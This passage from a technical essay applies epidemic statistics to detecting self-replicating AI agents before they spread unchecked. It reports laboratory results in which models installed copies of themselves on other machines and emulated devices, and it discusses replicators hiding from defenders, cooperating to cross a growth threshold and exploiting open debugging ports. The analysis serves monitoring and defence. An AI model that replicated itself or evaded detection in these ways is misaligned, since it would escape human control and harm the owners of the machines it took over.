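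Including old records can also hide a recent rise in R. Suppose a database contains 100 copies from a period when R was 0.2, of which 80 were introductions. Someone then releases a more capable open model and R rises to 0.9, so only 5 of the next 50 copies are introductions. The estimate from all 150 copies is 1 − 85/150, or 0.43. The latest 50 alone give 0.9, although an estimate based on five introductions is rough.

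*Bayesian Monitoring of Emerging Infectious Diseases* proposes a way to track R over time for diseases below the threshold. Applied to UK measles case data from 1995 to 2002, the method could identify when rumours about the MMR vaccine began to affect vaccination. For replicators, an analyst could also start a new estimate whenever a capable open model came out, since each copy's record already includes its model and version.

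## Would fluctuations in the counts give an earlier warning?

All of these estimates require examining individual copies to find out where they came from or how long they ran. Weekly totals are much easier to collect. A rising total is poor evidence about R, but its fluctuations might be more useful. When R is close to 1, chance surges in the number of copies are larger and take longer to die away. Researchers who study ecosystems and the climate look for similar behaviour before abrupt changes, and call it critical slowing down.

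### Why surges last longer near the threshold

Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, give the mathematics for a disease that keeps arriving from outside, and it carries over directly to replicators. Suppose that introductions occur at random at an average rate of v per day, that each copy runs for L days on average, and that copying and removal happen at steady rates. If R stays below 1, the number of live copies settles into a pattern with

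mean = vL/(1 − R)

variance = mean/(1 − R)

correlation between counts t days apart = e^(−(1 − R)t/L)

The mean number of copies running at once is vL/(1 − R), because v chains start each day, each chain has an average of 1/(1 − R) copies (from earlier sections), and each copy runs for L days.

The variance is the average squared distance of the count from its mean. If copies never replicated, the variance would equal the mean, as it does for independent random arrivals. Replication makes copies arrive in chains, which raises the variance to 1/(1 − R) times the mean. This factor is also the mean chain size.

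To see how long the counts stay correlated, suppose chance has left more copies running than usual. Defenders remove a fraction 1/L of them each day, but each copy makes R/L new ones a day, so the excess shrinks by only a fraction (1 − R)/L per day. About 37% of it is left after L/(1 − R) days. This period, called the correlation time, grows without limit as R approaches 1.

The table applies the formulas to one introduction a week and a mean lifetime of three days.

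| R | Mean live copies | Variance ÷ mean | Correlation time | Share of the time with no live copies | Correlation times in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 days | 55% | 61 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 4 | 12 days | 45% | 30 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 10 | 30 days | 33% | 12 |
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 20 | 60 days | 26% | 6 |

The last column shows why these changes would be hard to detect despite their apparent size. The slowing down that is supposed to provide the warning also makes successive counts more alike, so each one adds less information. At R = 0.9, counts taken a day apart are nearly the same observation, and a year of daily counts contains only about twelve independent stretches. Even if investigators counted every live copy every day, their average for the year would have a standard error of about 2.5 around the true mean of 4.3.

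R is also unlikely to stay at 0.9 for a year. Success in Palisade's replication test rose fivefold in about three months, or three correlation times.

### Simulated epidemics

In *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, O'Regan and Drake (2013) derived formulas for how several of these signals should change as a disease approaches the threshold from either direction. They then simulated 500 epidemics for each direction and calculated the signals from a moving window of recent data, as a health agency would.

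The signals worked well for diseases nearing elimination, when R falls towards 1 from above, but badly for emerging diseases. One set of simulations used a population of 100,000 with 14 introductions a year, and R rose from about 0.7 to 1 over roughly ten years. The variance increased slightly and the other signals showed no marked trend, so the results overlapped heavily with those from simulations in which nothing was changing. In one example, outbreaks also stayed small and sporadic for at least ten years after R had passed 1.

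Part of the trouble was that O'Regan and Drake's theory assumed fluctuations follow a bell curve around the mean, which is reasonable when thousands of people are infected but not when the count is usually zero or one. The formulas above avoid this approximation. Brett, Drake and Rohani tested them on simulated diseases with one introduction a week and infections that lasted a week, while R rose from 0 to 2 over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Most signals responded clearly before R reached 1, provided the rise took longer than 10 years. One exception was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It doesn't change because the standard deviation and the mean both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − R).

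In the 20-year simulations, R took ten years to reach 1, or about 520 lifetimes of an infection. That many lifetimes would take more than four years for copies that last three days, and 65 days for copies that last three hours. Matching the simulations in the three-hour case would require eight introductions a day.

A faster rise in R makes the signals less reliable because each window averages over a wider range of conditions. In the 10-year simulations, R increased by 0.38 within each 100-week window, and a shorter window would have contained too few data. Single readings were also hard to interpret. In simulations with a one-year window, a variance of 40 was compatible with any R from about 0.8 to 1.1.

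Brett, Drake and Rohani also fitted two models to the counts, one with a constant R and one with a rising R, and checked whether the second fitted much better. The method worked best when R rose quickly. With at least 200 weeks of data and a rise from 0 to 2 within 20 years, it detected the change before R reached the threshold more than 75% of the time. In one example, fitting six years of simulated data gave a predicted crossing after 10.5 years, and the true crossing was after 10. But the researchers supplied the true introduction and recovery rates. An analyst who knew those rates could estimate a steady R from the mean, as 1 − vL/mean, without using fluctuations.

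### A detector tested on real outbreaks

The most encouraging results come from *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* (Brett and Rohani, 2020), which combined eight signals into one score: the mean, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, variance-to-mean ratio, correlation between successive counts, correlation between counts two periods apart, and the skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution.

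To decide how much weight each signal should get, the researchers simulated 10,000 records of a disease similar to mumps. In half of them R rose to 1 over ten years, and in the other half it had no overall trend. The records also differed in population size, introduction rate and the share of cases reported. The researchers then fitted the weights that best separated the two groups and set the alarm at the score that minimized the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates. Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation got most of the weight, even though the last two were the worst signals when used alone.

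Brett and Rohani then applied the detector to real diseases without refitting it.

| Outbreak | Warning | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mumps, England, 2004–05 | About 4 years nationally | Many false alarms in individual local authorities before 2004 |
| Whooping cough, United States, from 1980 | Almost all 37 resurgent states above the alarm level from 1990 | 30–50% of the 12 other states also above it |
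| Plague, Madagascar, 2017 | About 30 days | None reported |
| Dengue type 2, Puerto Rico, 2006 | 18 months | An earlier alarm in 1998, with only a small outbreak |
| Dengue type 3, Puerto Rico, 2008 | About 6 months | Above the alarm level from roughly 1999 to 2004, around a small outbreak |

Impressively, one detector gave some warning of such different diseases. But its alarms would be hard to act on, because the outbreak could be a month or four years away. Brett and Rohani say the score measures whether R is approaching 1 and doesn't predict when an outbreak will happen or how large it will be. They also warn that frequent false alarms could lead people to ignore the detector. A higher alarm level would reduce false alarms, but would have shortened the warning for mumps.

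Its accuracy on simulated data was modest. About 68% of the time, the score was higher for a record with a rising R than for one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. The 68% figure pools all ten years of each record, including early years when there was little to detect.

The detector also worked best on the simulated data when counts from three years earlier had half the weight of the latest ones. Three years is about 57 generations of mumps, and 57 generations of a replicator with a three-day generation time would take just under six months. A new open model could easily come out in that time and might change R abruptly. Brett and Rohani say that no method based on trends in counts could anticipate an abrupt change in R.

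Few other studies have tested such signals on real outbreaks, according to *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O’Dea and colleagues, 2022). *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review by Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), finds that studies of similar diseases disagree about how the signals behave. It also says that achieving accuracy with little data is a major challenge.

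### Low counts and uneven reporting

Fluctuations in the counts can still be informative when many cases are missed. In *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018) simulated a 20-year rise in R from 0 to 1 with one introduction a week, and compared it with a disease that never spread between people. They varied the share of cases reported from 100% down to 0.4%. The mean and variance of the counts distinguished the two almost perfectly across that range, as long as reporting was not too erratic. The correlation between successive weekly counts ranked the two correctly 83% of the time even when only about 5% of cases were reported. These comparisons were easy because R was zero in one group, but the pattern was similar when R started at 0.5 and either rose or stayed constant.

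Reporting in bursts makes the warning signals far less reliable. In an extreme example from the same study, ten cases occur every week and one is reported on average, but 95.5% of weeks have no reports and a few have a great many. The variance of the reports is then 101, almost all of it from the reporting. All ten signals tested performed poorly when reporting was this erratic and the reports were totaled by month.

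Brett and colleagues think such erratic reporting is unlikely for an emerging disease, but it is more plausible for AI incidents. The rogue-agent disclosures of 2026 came in a wave, so counts by disclosure date would have shown a long surge regardless of R. Dating each copy from when it started would help, but investigators can do that only after examining it.

O'Dea and Drake (2018), in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, looked for signals that don't change when reporting improves. They simulated ten years of a disease with one introduction a week and infections that lasted a week. In one version, R rose from 0.5 to 0.9 while the health system reported half of all cases. In another, R stayed at 0.9 while reporting rose from 10% to 50%. The expected number of reports rose from one to five a week in both, so the mean could not show whether transmission or reporting had risen.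 In a third version, R rose while reporting fell, and the mean stayed at one report a week. Incident counts could likewise stay flat if replicators became better at hiding as they became better at copying themselves.

The signal they tested, the coincidence index, measures how often cases fall in the same week. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each week's count by that count minus one, averages the results, and divides by the square of the mean count. The index is about 1 when cases arrive independently. Four weeks with counts of 0, 0, 4 and 0 give 3, while four weeks with one case each give 0. In the tests, the index rose with R and did not depend on the share of cases reported.

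In a single simulated record, the random variation in the index was about five times as large as the change caused by the rise in R. O'Dea and Drake got a reliable signal by averaging 1,000 records. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of records, so about 25 would bring it down to the size of the change. But each simulated record had its own weekly introduction. Splitting one sparse worldwide record of AI incidents into 25 regional records would leave each one much emptier and add no information.

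### Which signals suit AI incidents

The formulas also show which signals respond to things other than R.

| Signal | R rises | More introductions | A larger share of copies found | Same number of introductions, but launched in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Variance | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Variance ÷ mean | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
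| Coincidence index | Rises | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Correlation time | Rises | No change | No change | No change |

Bulk launches could be especially misleading. Suppose people occasionally start fifty copies at once and none can replicate. The variance-to-mean ratio would be about 25, so the formula would give an R of 0.96 when the true value is zero. A copy that lands on a machine full of passwords and makes several more copies at once would also inflate the ratio.

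For replicators, the coincidence index can also miss much of a rise in R caused by slower takedown. In the three-day example, faster copying that raised R from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the index from 1.8 to 2.9, but slower takedown that raised R by the same amount would raise the index only to 2.1.

Correlation time looks like the best of the five. An analyst who knows the mean takedown time, L, can convert the correlation time into R, since R = 1 − L/(correlation time). O'Dea and Drake show that the correlation time is the same for counts of removals as for counts of live copies, which matters because defenders usually learn of a copy only when they remove it. But the table assumes that introductions and searches continue at a steady rate. If someone published a ready-made replicator and people spent a month trying it out, the counts would stay high for a month even if R were low.

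All of these signals would therefore work poorly with only a trickle of incidents. More introductions would make the mean more precise, but they wouldn't shorten the correlation time, so a year at R = 0.9 would still contain about twelve independent stretches. Shorter lifetimes would help more. If copies lasted three hours, the correlation time at R = 0.9 would be 30 hours, and three months would contain 72 stretches. The most suitable case is probably a self-spreading prompt on a large messaging platform, where copies might last hours and the company could count them automatically. Separate outbreaks on several platforms would also allow the kind of averaging O'Dea and Drake used.

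With only a few dozen incidents, the size of each outbreak is a more useful measure. Arinaminpathy and McLean propose an alarm that doesn't require an estimate of R. It gives an outbreak in progress a rarity score, which is −log₁₀ of the proportion of past outbreaks that were larger. If 1% were larger, the score is 2. A second version also scores the largest number of new cases in a day, and raises the alarm if either score is high enough. The method needs enough past outbreaks, since a record of only 20 can't distinguish a one-in-50 event from a one-in-1,000 event. Investigators must also know which copies belong to the same outbreak.

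Fluctuation signals use only counts. A cloud company could publish the number of suspected copies it removed each week, without tracing the copies or identifying its customers, and outsiders could calculate the signals from those numbers.

Where investigators have records of descent, the counts are mainly useful for checking whether those records are complete. In the earlier example, missing parents lowered the estimate of R from 0.9 to 0.27. With a mean takedown time of three days, an R of 0.27 implies a correlation time of about four days. If surges in the weekly counts took a month to fade, investigators would need to find out whether many parents were missing from the records or introductions were arriving in waves.

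## How many incidents would be needed to see the threshold coming?

Chain sizes are the most useful evidence when incidents are few, but estimates of R from a handful of chains have a wide margin of error. The margin depends on the number of chains, R itself, and most of all how much the number of copies varies from one replicator to another.

### The margin of error

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth, and about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors. For an R calculated from n finished chains with every copy recorded, it is roughly

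√(σ²(1 − R)/n), where σ² = R(1 + R/k)

Here σ² is the variance in the number of copies that each copy makes. It equals R when copying is even (k is very large). The rest of the formula comes from the number of observations. Each copy gives one observation, the number of copies it made, and below the threshold n chains contain n/(1 − R) copies on average.

In the earlier example, 20 introductions and 50 copies in total give an R of 0.6. With even copying, the standard error is 0.11, so R probably lies between about 0.4 and 0.8. With k = 0.2, the standard error doubles to 0.22, and the range runs from below 0.2 to just above 1.

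Even with complete tracing, estimates of R are uncertain when they come from few cases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports early values of R above 1 for all four models, but each came from only 19 to 30 infected assistants. The same reasoning, with the reported values of k, gives 95% ranges of about 0.8 to 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.6 to 3.6 for Kimi-K2.6. The ranges for the other two models also include 1. Only the pooled estimate from all 103 assistants, 1.66, is clearly above the threshold.

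Small samples also tend to give an R that is slightly too low. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found this in simulations. The bias was worse when copying was uneven, because a small sample often contains none of the rare large chains. They concluded that correcting the bias would seldom be worth the effort.

### Chains needed to detect a rise

Suppose that R used to be R₀ and an analyst wants to know whether it has risen to R₁. The analyst accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if R hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of raising the alarm if it has. That second figure is the test's statistical power. The number of chains required is about

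n = [(1.645a + 0.842b)/(R₁ − R₀)]²

where a is √(σ²(1 − R)) calculated at R₀, and b is the same quantity at R₁. To tell 0.9 from 0.5 with even copying, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, so n is (1.075/0.4)², or 7.2, which rounds up to 8 chains.

| Change to detect | Even copying | k = 1 | k = 0.36 (monkeypox) | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 19 | 50 |
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | 37 | 58 | 94 | 242 |
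| From 0.7 to 0.9 | 26 | 45 | 78 | 215 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 83 | 152 | 274 | 769 |

How unevenly a replicator copies matters about as much as the size of the change. Detecting the change takes roughly six to nine times as many chains when k = 0.1 as when copying is even, because a few prolific copies account for most of the total and a short record may contain none of them.

These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is a rough approximation for small numbers. Under the exact distribution of the total number of copies, with 8 introductions and even copying, an alarm set at 28 or more copies would go off 4% of the time at R = 0.5 and 77% of the time at R = 0.9, so the table is nearly right. The table is too optimistic for 50 introductions with k = 0.1. An alarm set at 168 copies would have the intended 5% false-alarm rate, but would detect an R of 0.9 only about 70% of the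 time. Reaching 80% takes about 70 introductions. The figures for a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 are more accurate, with power within two or three percentage points of 80% at both ends of the row.

The table also assumes that the analyst knows the old R exactly. No confirmed chain of replicators is on record, so there is no old value to compare with yet. An analyst who has to estimate R in both periods needs about 14 chains per period to tell 0.9 from 0.5 with even copying, and about 93 with k = 0.1.

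Such comparisons are hard to make with data from real outbreaks. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* (Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam, 2014) examined whether MERS, a coronavirus that people catch from animals, had become less contagious during 2013. Before June, 21 chains contained 81 cases, which gives an R of 0.74. From June to early August, 19 chains contained 28 cases, which gives 0.32. The evidence was too weak to rule out chance as the cause of this drop, so health authorities could not credit their control measures with halving R.

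The same researchers did find a clear difference for measles. They estimated R at 0.51 from 166 chains in the United States and 0.82 from 49 chains in Canada. The difference was smaller than for MERS, but the measles data included more than five times as many chains.

For monkeypox, Blumberg and colleagues calculated that 200 clusters would give 70% power to detect a rise in R from 0.3, its value in the 1980s, to 0.5. By the formula above, about 70 clusters would be enough if the 1980s value were known exactly, so most of the 200 are needed because that value is uncertain. Field teams recorded 760 cases between 2005 and 2007, enough in principle for 95% power to detect a rise to 0.55. But the cluster sizes were not available, so nobody could use the cases to estimate R. A register of several hundred AI copies would have the same problem if it did not record which copies belonged to the same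 cluster.

### When no introduction makes a copy

The first records will probably consist of isolated introductions. For such records, the chain formula gives an R of zero with a standard error of zero, which is absurd. A better approach is to find the largest R that could plausibly have produced that many introductions without further spread.

An introduction makes no copies with probability e^(−R) if copying is even, and (1 + R/k)^(−k) if it is uneven. If none of the introductions makes a copy, the upper limit on R is the value at which the chance of that result falls to 5%. For ten introductions with even copying, solving e^(−10R) = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 0.3.

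| Introductions, none of which made a copy | Even copying | k = 1 | k = 0.36 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Ten failures in a row would be reassuring if copying were even across introductions, but would be consistent with an R well above the threshold if k were 0.1. At R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, 79% of introductions make no copies, so ten in a row would fail 10% of the time.

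An analyst can't tell from the failures alone which column applies, because estimating k requires some copies that spread. Until the first real chain, the analyst has to borrow a value from elsewhere. The values in *Share-Borne AI Virus* range from 0.37 to over 1,000, which doesn't narrow the choice much. A cautious analyst would use a low k until about 20 introductions had failed, after which the choice makes less difference.

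The limits also assume that investigators would have noticed any copies. If they would have noticed only three in ten copies, each limit is more than three times as high, and ten failures are compatible with an R of 1 when copying is spread evenly among replicators.

### How long the wait would be

The number of chains translates directly into time, because each chain needs its own introduction.

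| Change to detect | Chains | At one introduction a week | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9, even copying | 8 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.7 to 0.9, even copying | 26 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 0.5 to 0.9, k = 0.1 | 50 (70 by the exact calculation) | 12 to 16 months | 4 to 6 years |
| 0.7 to 0.9, k = 0.1 | 215 | 4 years | 18 years |

Even one recorded introduction a month may be optimistic. The four breaches that Anthropic found in its own tests occurred within about seven months, and none of the breaches involved replication. At that rate, it would take about 14 months to collect 8 chains and ten years to collect 70.

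AI capabilities change much faster than that. In tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate of successive Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce published research results, went from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic forecast that small models could replicate by the end of 2026, only eleven weeks before that date. At one introduction a week, that is enough time for 11 chains.

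More introductions would shorten the wait. If criminals began launching a replicator every day, an analyst could collect 70 chains in ten weeks, but surveillance would then work best when the danger was already greatest.

#### Old chains go stale

A gradual rise in R makes old records misleading, just as a sudden jump does. For example, R might climb steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over a year, with one introduction a week.

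| Chains used | Number | Estimate of R, on average | Standard error, even copying | Standard error, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months | 52 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Last 6 months | 26 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Last 3 months | 13 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Using the whole year gives a fairly precise estimate of R that is much too low. Using only the last three months gives an estimate closer to the truth, but with k = 0.1 the standard error is so large that an R of 0.6 would look almost as plausible as 0.9. No choice of window solves this, because there are too few recent chains.

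If R jumps when someone releases a new model, the count of incidents has to start again from the release date. Sorting chains by model is then better than sorting them by date, because people will keep launching older replicators. Epidemiologists compare virus variants in a similar way. Tran-Kiem and Bedford developed a statistical test that uses the sizes of clusters of identical sequences to assess whether one genetic variant spreads more than another. An equivalent test for replicators would need enough chains for each model, and splitting an already short record among five models would leave few chains for each.

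#### The largest chains are still running

Unfinished chains distort the estimate more as R approaches 1. Suppose 100 introductions occurred 30 days ago, R is 0.9, copies last three days on average, and the rates of copying and removal are constant. About 94 or 95 of the chains will have died out. The other five or six will still be active and will contain almost half of all the copies made so far.

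An analyst who counts only finished chains would leave out those five or six and estimate R at about 0.73. Counting every chain at its current size would give a better estimate, 0.85, but that is still too low.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* ran into the same difficulty when measuring how many hops an attack survived. In 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simulation ended or the attack infected every assistant before it had clearly died out. The researchers counted a chain as finished only if at least three time steps had passed since its deepest hop and some assistants were still uninfected. They chose three steps because 90% of the observed delays between hops were no longer than that. After correcting for unfinished chains, they estimated that 85% of the DeepSeek chains would still be alive at the seventh hop. In the raw data, only 76% reached the fourth.

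### A test that updates with every copy

Waiting for a fixed number of chains wastes information, because strong evidence may arrive early. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, updates a score with each observation and stops as soon as the score is decisive.

To tell an R of 0.9 from 0.5, the score starts at 1. Each time defenders remove a copy and establish how many copies it made, the analyst multiplies the score by the probability of that number at R = 0.9 divided by its probability at R = 0.5. An alarm at 16 and a stand-down at 0.21 give roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. (The limits are 80% ÷ 5% and 20% ÷ 95%.)

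| Observation | Even copying | k = 0.36 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that made no copies | × 0.67 | × 0.87 | × 0.95 |
| A copy that made one | × 1.2 | × 1.07 | × 1.03 |
| A copy that made five | × 13 | × 2.4 | × 1.4 |
| A copy that made 19 | × 47,000 | × 43 | × 4.1 |
| Isolated introductions needed to stand down | 4 | 12 | 31 |

Since the test works copy by copy, it can use a chain that is still growing. It is also much quicker than a fixed test, which waits for a set number of chains. If R is 0.9 and copying is even, it needs an average of 15 to 20 copies to reach a decision, compared with about 80 for the fixed test. With k = 0.1, it needs an average of somewhat more than 100, compared with about 700.

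The analyst has to choose k in advance, and the test is very sensitive to that choice. If the analyst had assumed that copying was spread evenly, the Kimi-K2.6 assistant that infected 19 others would have been enough to set off the alarm thousands of times over. With k = 0.1, it would only be suggestive. But setting k too low makes the test slow.

After standing down, the analyst starts again at 1, because R may rise later. Each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. With even copying and a true R of 0.5, a false alarm would occur about once in 130 introductions, or every two and a half years at one introduction a week.

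The test is faster if R has already passed 1, because a single surviving chain then produces as many copies as the analyst needs. With k = 1 and an R of 1.25, about 17 copies would be enough on average. If each copy makes another every four days and lasts five days, a surviving chain would reach that number in two to three weeks, with perhaps ten copies running at that point. The test would then detect an outbreak early, but too late to warn that one was coming. This estimate assumes that defenders record every copy as soon as they remove it.

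### The first third-generation copy

A simpler alarm, which doesn't require estimating R, is the first confirmed third-generation copy. An introduced replicator is the first generation, the copies it makes are the second, and the copies those make are the third. A confirmed third-generation copy would prove that a replicator's copies can also replicate outside the laboratory.

A replicator released by a person may have advantages that its descendants lack. The person may have picked its first target or supplied a stolen password. The descendants may also run a different model, as in Palisade's tests, where Opus 4.6 installed copies of a much less capable Qwen model. Smallpox in Europe between 1958 and 1973 shows a similar gap. Blumberg and colleagues estimate that each imported case infected 3.14 people on average, while each person infected in Europe infected only 0.79. Anyone looking only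 at the imported cases' infection rate would have expected an epidemic. Blumberg and colleagues attribute the difference to quarantine and other controls, which were in place by the time local cases appeared.

*Detecting Emerging Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Virus in Human Households* investigates a similar question for bird flu, namely how many households a study needs to detect secondary human-to-human transmission. The researchers used a Dutch study of 24 households and ran 1,000 simulations for each scenario, some with 24 households and others with multiples of 24. They noted that studies as small as the Dutch one may be typical for viruses that don't yet spread well between people.

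A third-generation copy is evidence that R is well above zero, but only weak evidence that R is close to 1. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten introductions leads to a third generation.

| True R | Even copying | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 45% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 65% |

At R = 0.5 with even copying, the alarm would very likely go off within ten introductions, even though every chain would still die out quickly. With k = 0.1, it could easily fail to go off at R = 0.9. The alarm also requires investigators to find a complete line of descent. If they have a 30% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they will find all three members of a given line only about one time in 37.

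An unusually large chain is another possible trigger. For monkeypox, besides the limit of 17 cases mentioned earlier, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith suggest that a chain of 31 cases among 100 chains would mean R had almost certainly increased. Both limits depend on an R of 0.3 and a k of 0.36, which came from years of fieldwork. Setting similar limits for replicators would require comparable data.

### Starting from laboratory results

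With so few incidents, an analyst's prior beliefs will strongly influence the estimate. Laboratory results can provide a starting point, but Wu and colleagues warn against reading R directly from a benchmark that measures a single step. They point out that limited capacity, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and access controls can all move the threshold, so R has to be estimated where the agents run.

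A simplified example shows how laboratory tests and incident data combine. Suppose laboratory tests lead an analyst to assign an 80% chance to an R of 0.2 and a 20% chance to an R of 0.9. Ten introductions then produce no copies. The chance that R is 0.9 falls from 20% to below 0.3% if k is 1, but only to 7% if k is 0.1.

A new laboratory result can also change the estimate suddenly. If an open model appears with five times the success rate of its predecessor, the analyst should raise the starting estimate for replicators that use it, and the ten earlier failures are very weak evidence about them. During the first weeks after such a release, the laboratory result is almost the only evidence available. Searching harder as soon as the model is released would be a small burden compared with the risk of waiting for 50 chains.

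### False alarms and missed alarms

The 5% and 20% used above are conventions from medicine and social science, and nothing about replicators makes them the right choice. If a missed alarm would do 20 times as much harm as a false one, defenders should act whenever the chance of a high R is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the example of ten failed introductions, they would relax if k were 1 but stay on alert if k were 0.1. Starting from the original 20% chance of a high R, it would take 4 failed introductions to get below 1 in 21 if k were 1, and 14 if k were 0.1.

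Missing the warning is worse if R jumps than if it rises slowly. If R rises slowly and the alarm fails at 0.9, outbreaks still die out, and the test may still detect the rise from later chains. If R jumps from 0.2 to 1.5 when a new model comes out, an outbreak may become self-sustaining before the test can detect the change.

False alarms also do harm. Defenders might shut down thousands of legitimate agents or take cloud servers offline, and after two false alarms, people might ignore the third alarm. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An agency that tests ten separate batches of chains, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if R never changes.

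Estimating k from the data avoids the extra false alarms that come from assuming too high a value, but with few chains it makes the test less likely than intended to report a change. In Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations with only 20 chains and a constant R, the test reported a change 1.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

No single alarm level suits both kinds of error, so defenders could respond in steps. A confirmed third-generation copy, or the release of a much more capable open model, would justify less disruptive measures such as preserving logs, searching similar machines and asking other companies to do the same. Those searches would also find more chains for the sequential test. Defenders could reserve the most disruptive measures, such as disconnecting whole classes of machine, for a sequential score that passes 16 with a low value of k.

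## When would small outbreaks give a false picture?

Even a long record of chains can mislead, because every estimate based on it depends on the next replicator behaving like the earlier ones. R may change after the last recorded chain, or the record may be missing the copies that matter most.

### Sudden jumps

Copying takes several stages, and failure at any one stops it. Suppose that a copy attacks 20 machines before its removal, and that each attack gets through each of the first four stages 80% of the time but the fifth only 1% of the time. Its R is 20 × 0.8⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.08. More than nine in ten introductions would make no copies, and perfecting the first four stages would raise R only to 0.2. If a new model then raises success at the fifth stage to 20%, R becomes 1.6.

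Air and colleagues found a milder case of this. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, gained full control of the target in 36% of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, gained full control in 81% of 31 runs and produced a working copy in 13%. That is only four runs, and if the two models were equally good at copying themselves, all four would still fall to the newer model about 9% of the time. The two models have the same number of parameters and ran on the same hardware, so anyone who can run the older one can switch to the newer one on the day of its release.

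Model size limits AI replicators on cheap household devices. In Anthropic's October experiments, GLM-5.2 spread files to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server, and it installed a much smaller Llama model on the devices. R for a replicator that runs entirely on such devices is therefore close to zero today. It could stay there until somebody releases a model small enough to run on them and capable enough to spread by itself.

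A newly discovered software flaw can have the same effect by increasing f, the fraction of attempts that meet an easy target. With a takedown time of two days and the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, R is about 0.2 if f is 1% and 1.5 if f is 8%. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* describes a suitable weakness in some cheap Android TV boxes, which left the factory with a debugging port open to anyone. A botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called Kimwolf exploited devices of this kind. Millions of such boxes relay other people's internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. A replicator able to run on them would start with a huge supply of easy targets.

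Chain sizes can't reveal a jump in advance. Arinaminpathy and McLean compared their simulations with bird flu clusters in Indonesia and found the clusters compatible with both a gradual and an abrupt route to sustained spread. By then, the virus had caused more than 400 human cases worldwide. Their rarity alarm reacts quickly once spread takes off. In simulations of the gradual route, it went off after an average of 5.8 cases, or 4.2 if it also used daily case numbers. But they didn't let it go off during the first 400 introductions. This gave it far more past outbreaks for comparison than anyone is likely to have for replicators.

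Failed attempts are more informative. In the five-stage example, 41% of attempts reach the last stage, so a log of where each attempt stopped would show that a single improvement could make R jump. Laboratory tests of each new open model on each type of hardware would show whether that improvement had arrived. For software flaws, the equivalent is a scan of how many reachable machines have the flaw and how quickly their owners are patching it.

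### Cooperation between copies

The chain formulas also assume that copies succeed or fail independently. In Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model, agents that cooperate can grow in number in a large group but would die out in a small one. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

The model treats an attempt to add agents as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work required and solves a fixed fraction of the cases that were still failing. If N agents divide the search between them without duplicating work, their chance of success is

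p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that somebody has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). As with independent agents, the population grows only if the chance of success exceeds μ/κ, the fraction of agents lost per interval divided by the number each agent adds after a success. The group reaches that point at a size of

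N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked case, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but repeated doublings eventually raise R above 1. The values of R below are calculated from the formula.

| Agents working together | Chance of success | R |
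|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

An investigator who had seen only groups of 16 would estimate R at 0.5, which is correct for groups of that size. A group below the boundary of 463 agents can also cross it by chance. Suppose a success doubles the group and a fifth of the existing agents disappear in each interval. A group of 300 then has about a 19% chance, in any interval, of a success that takes it to 540.

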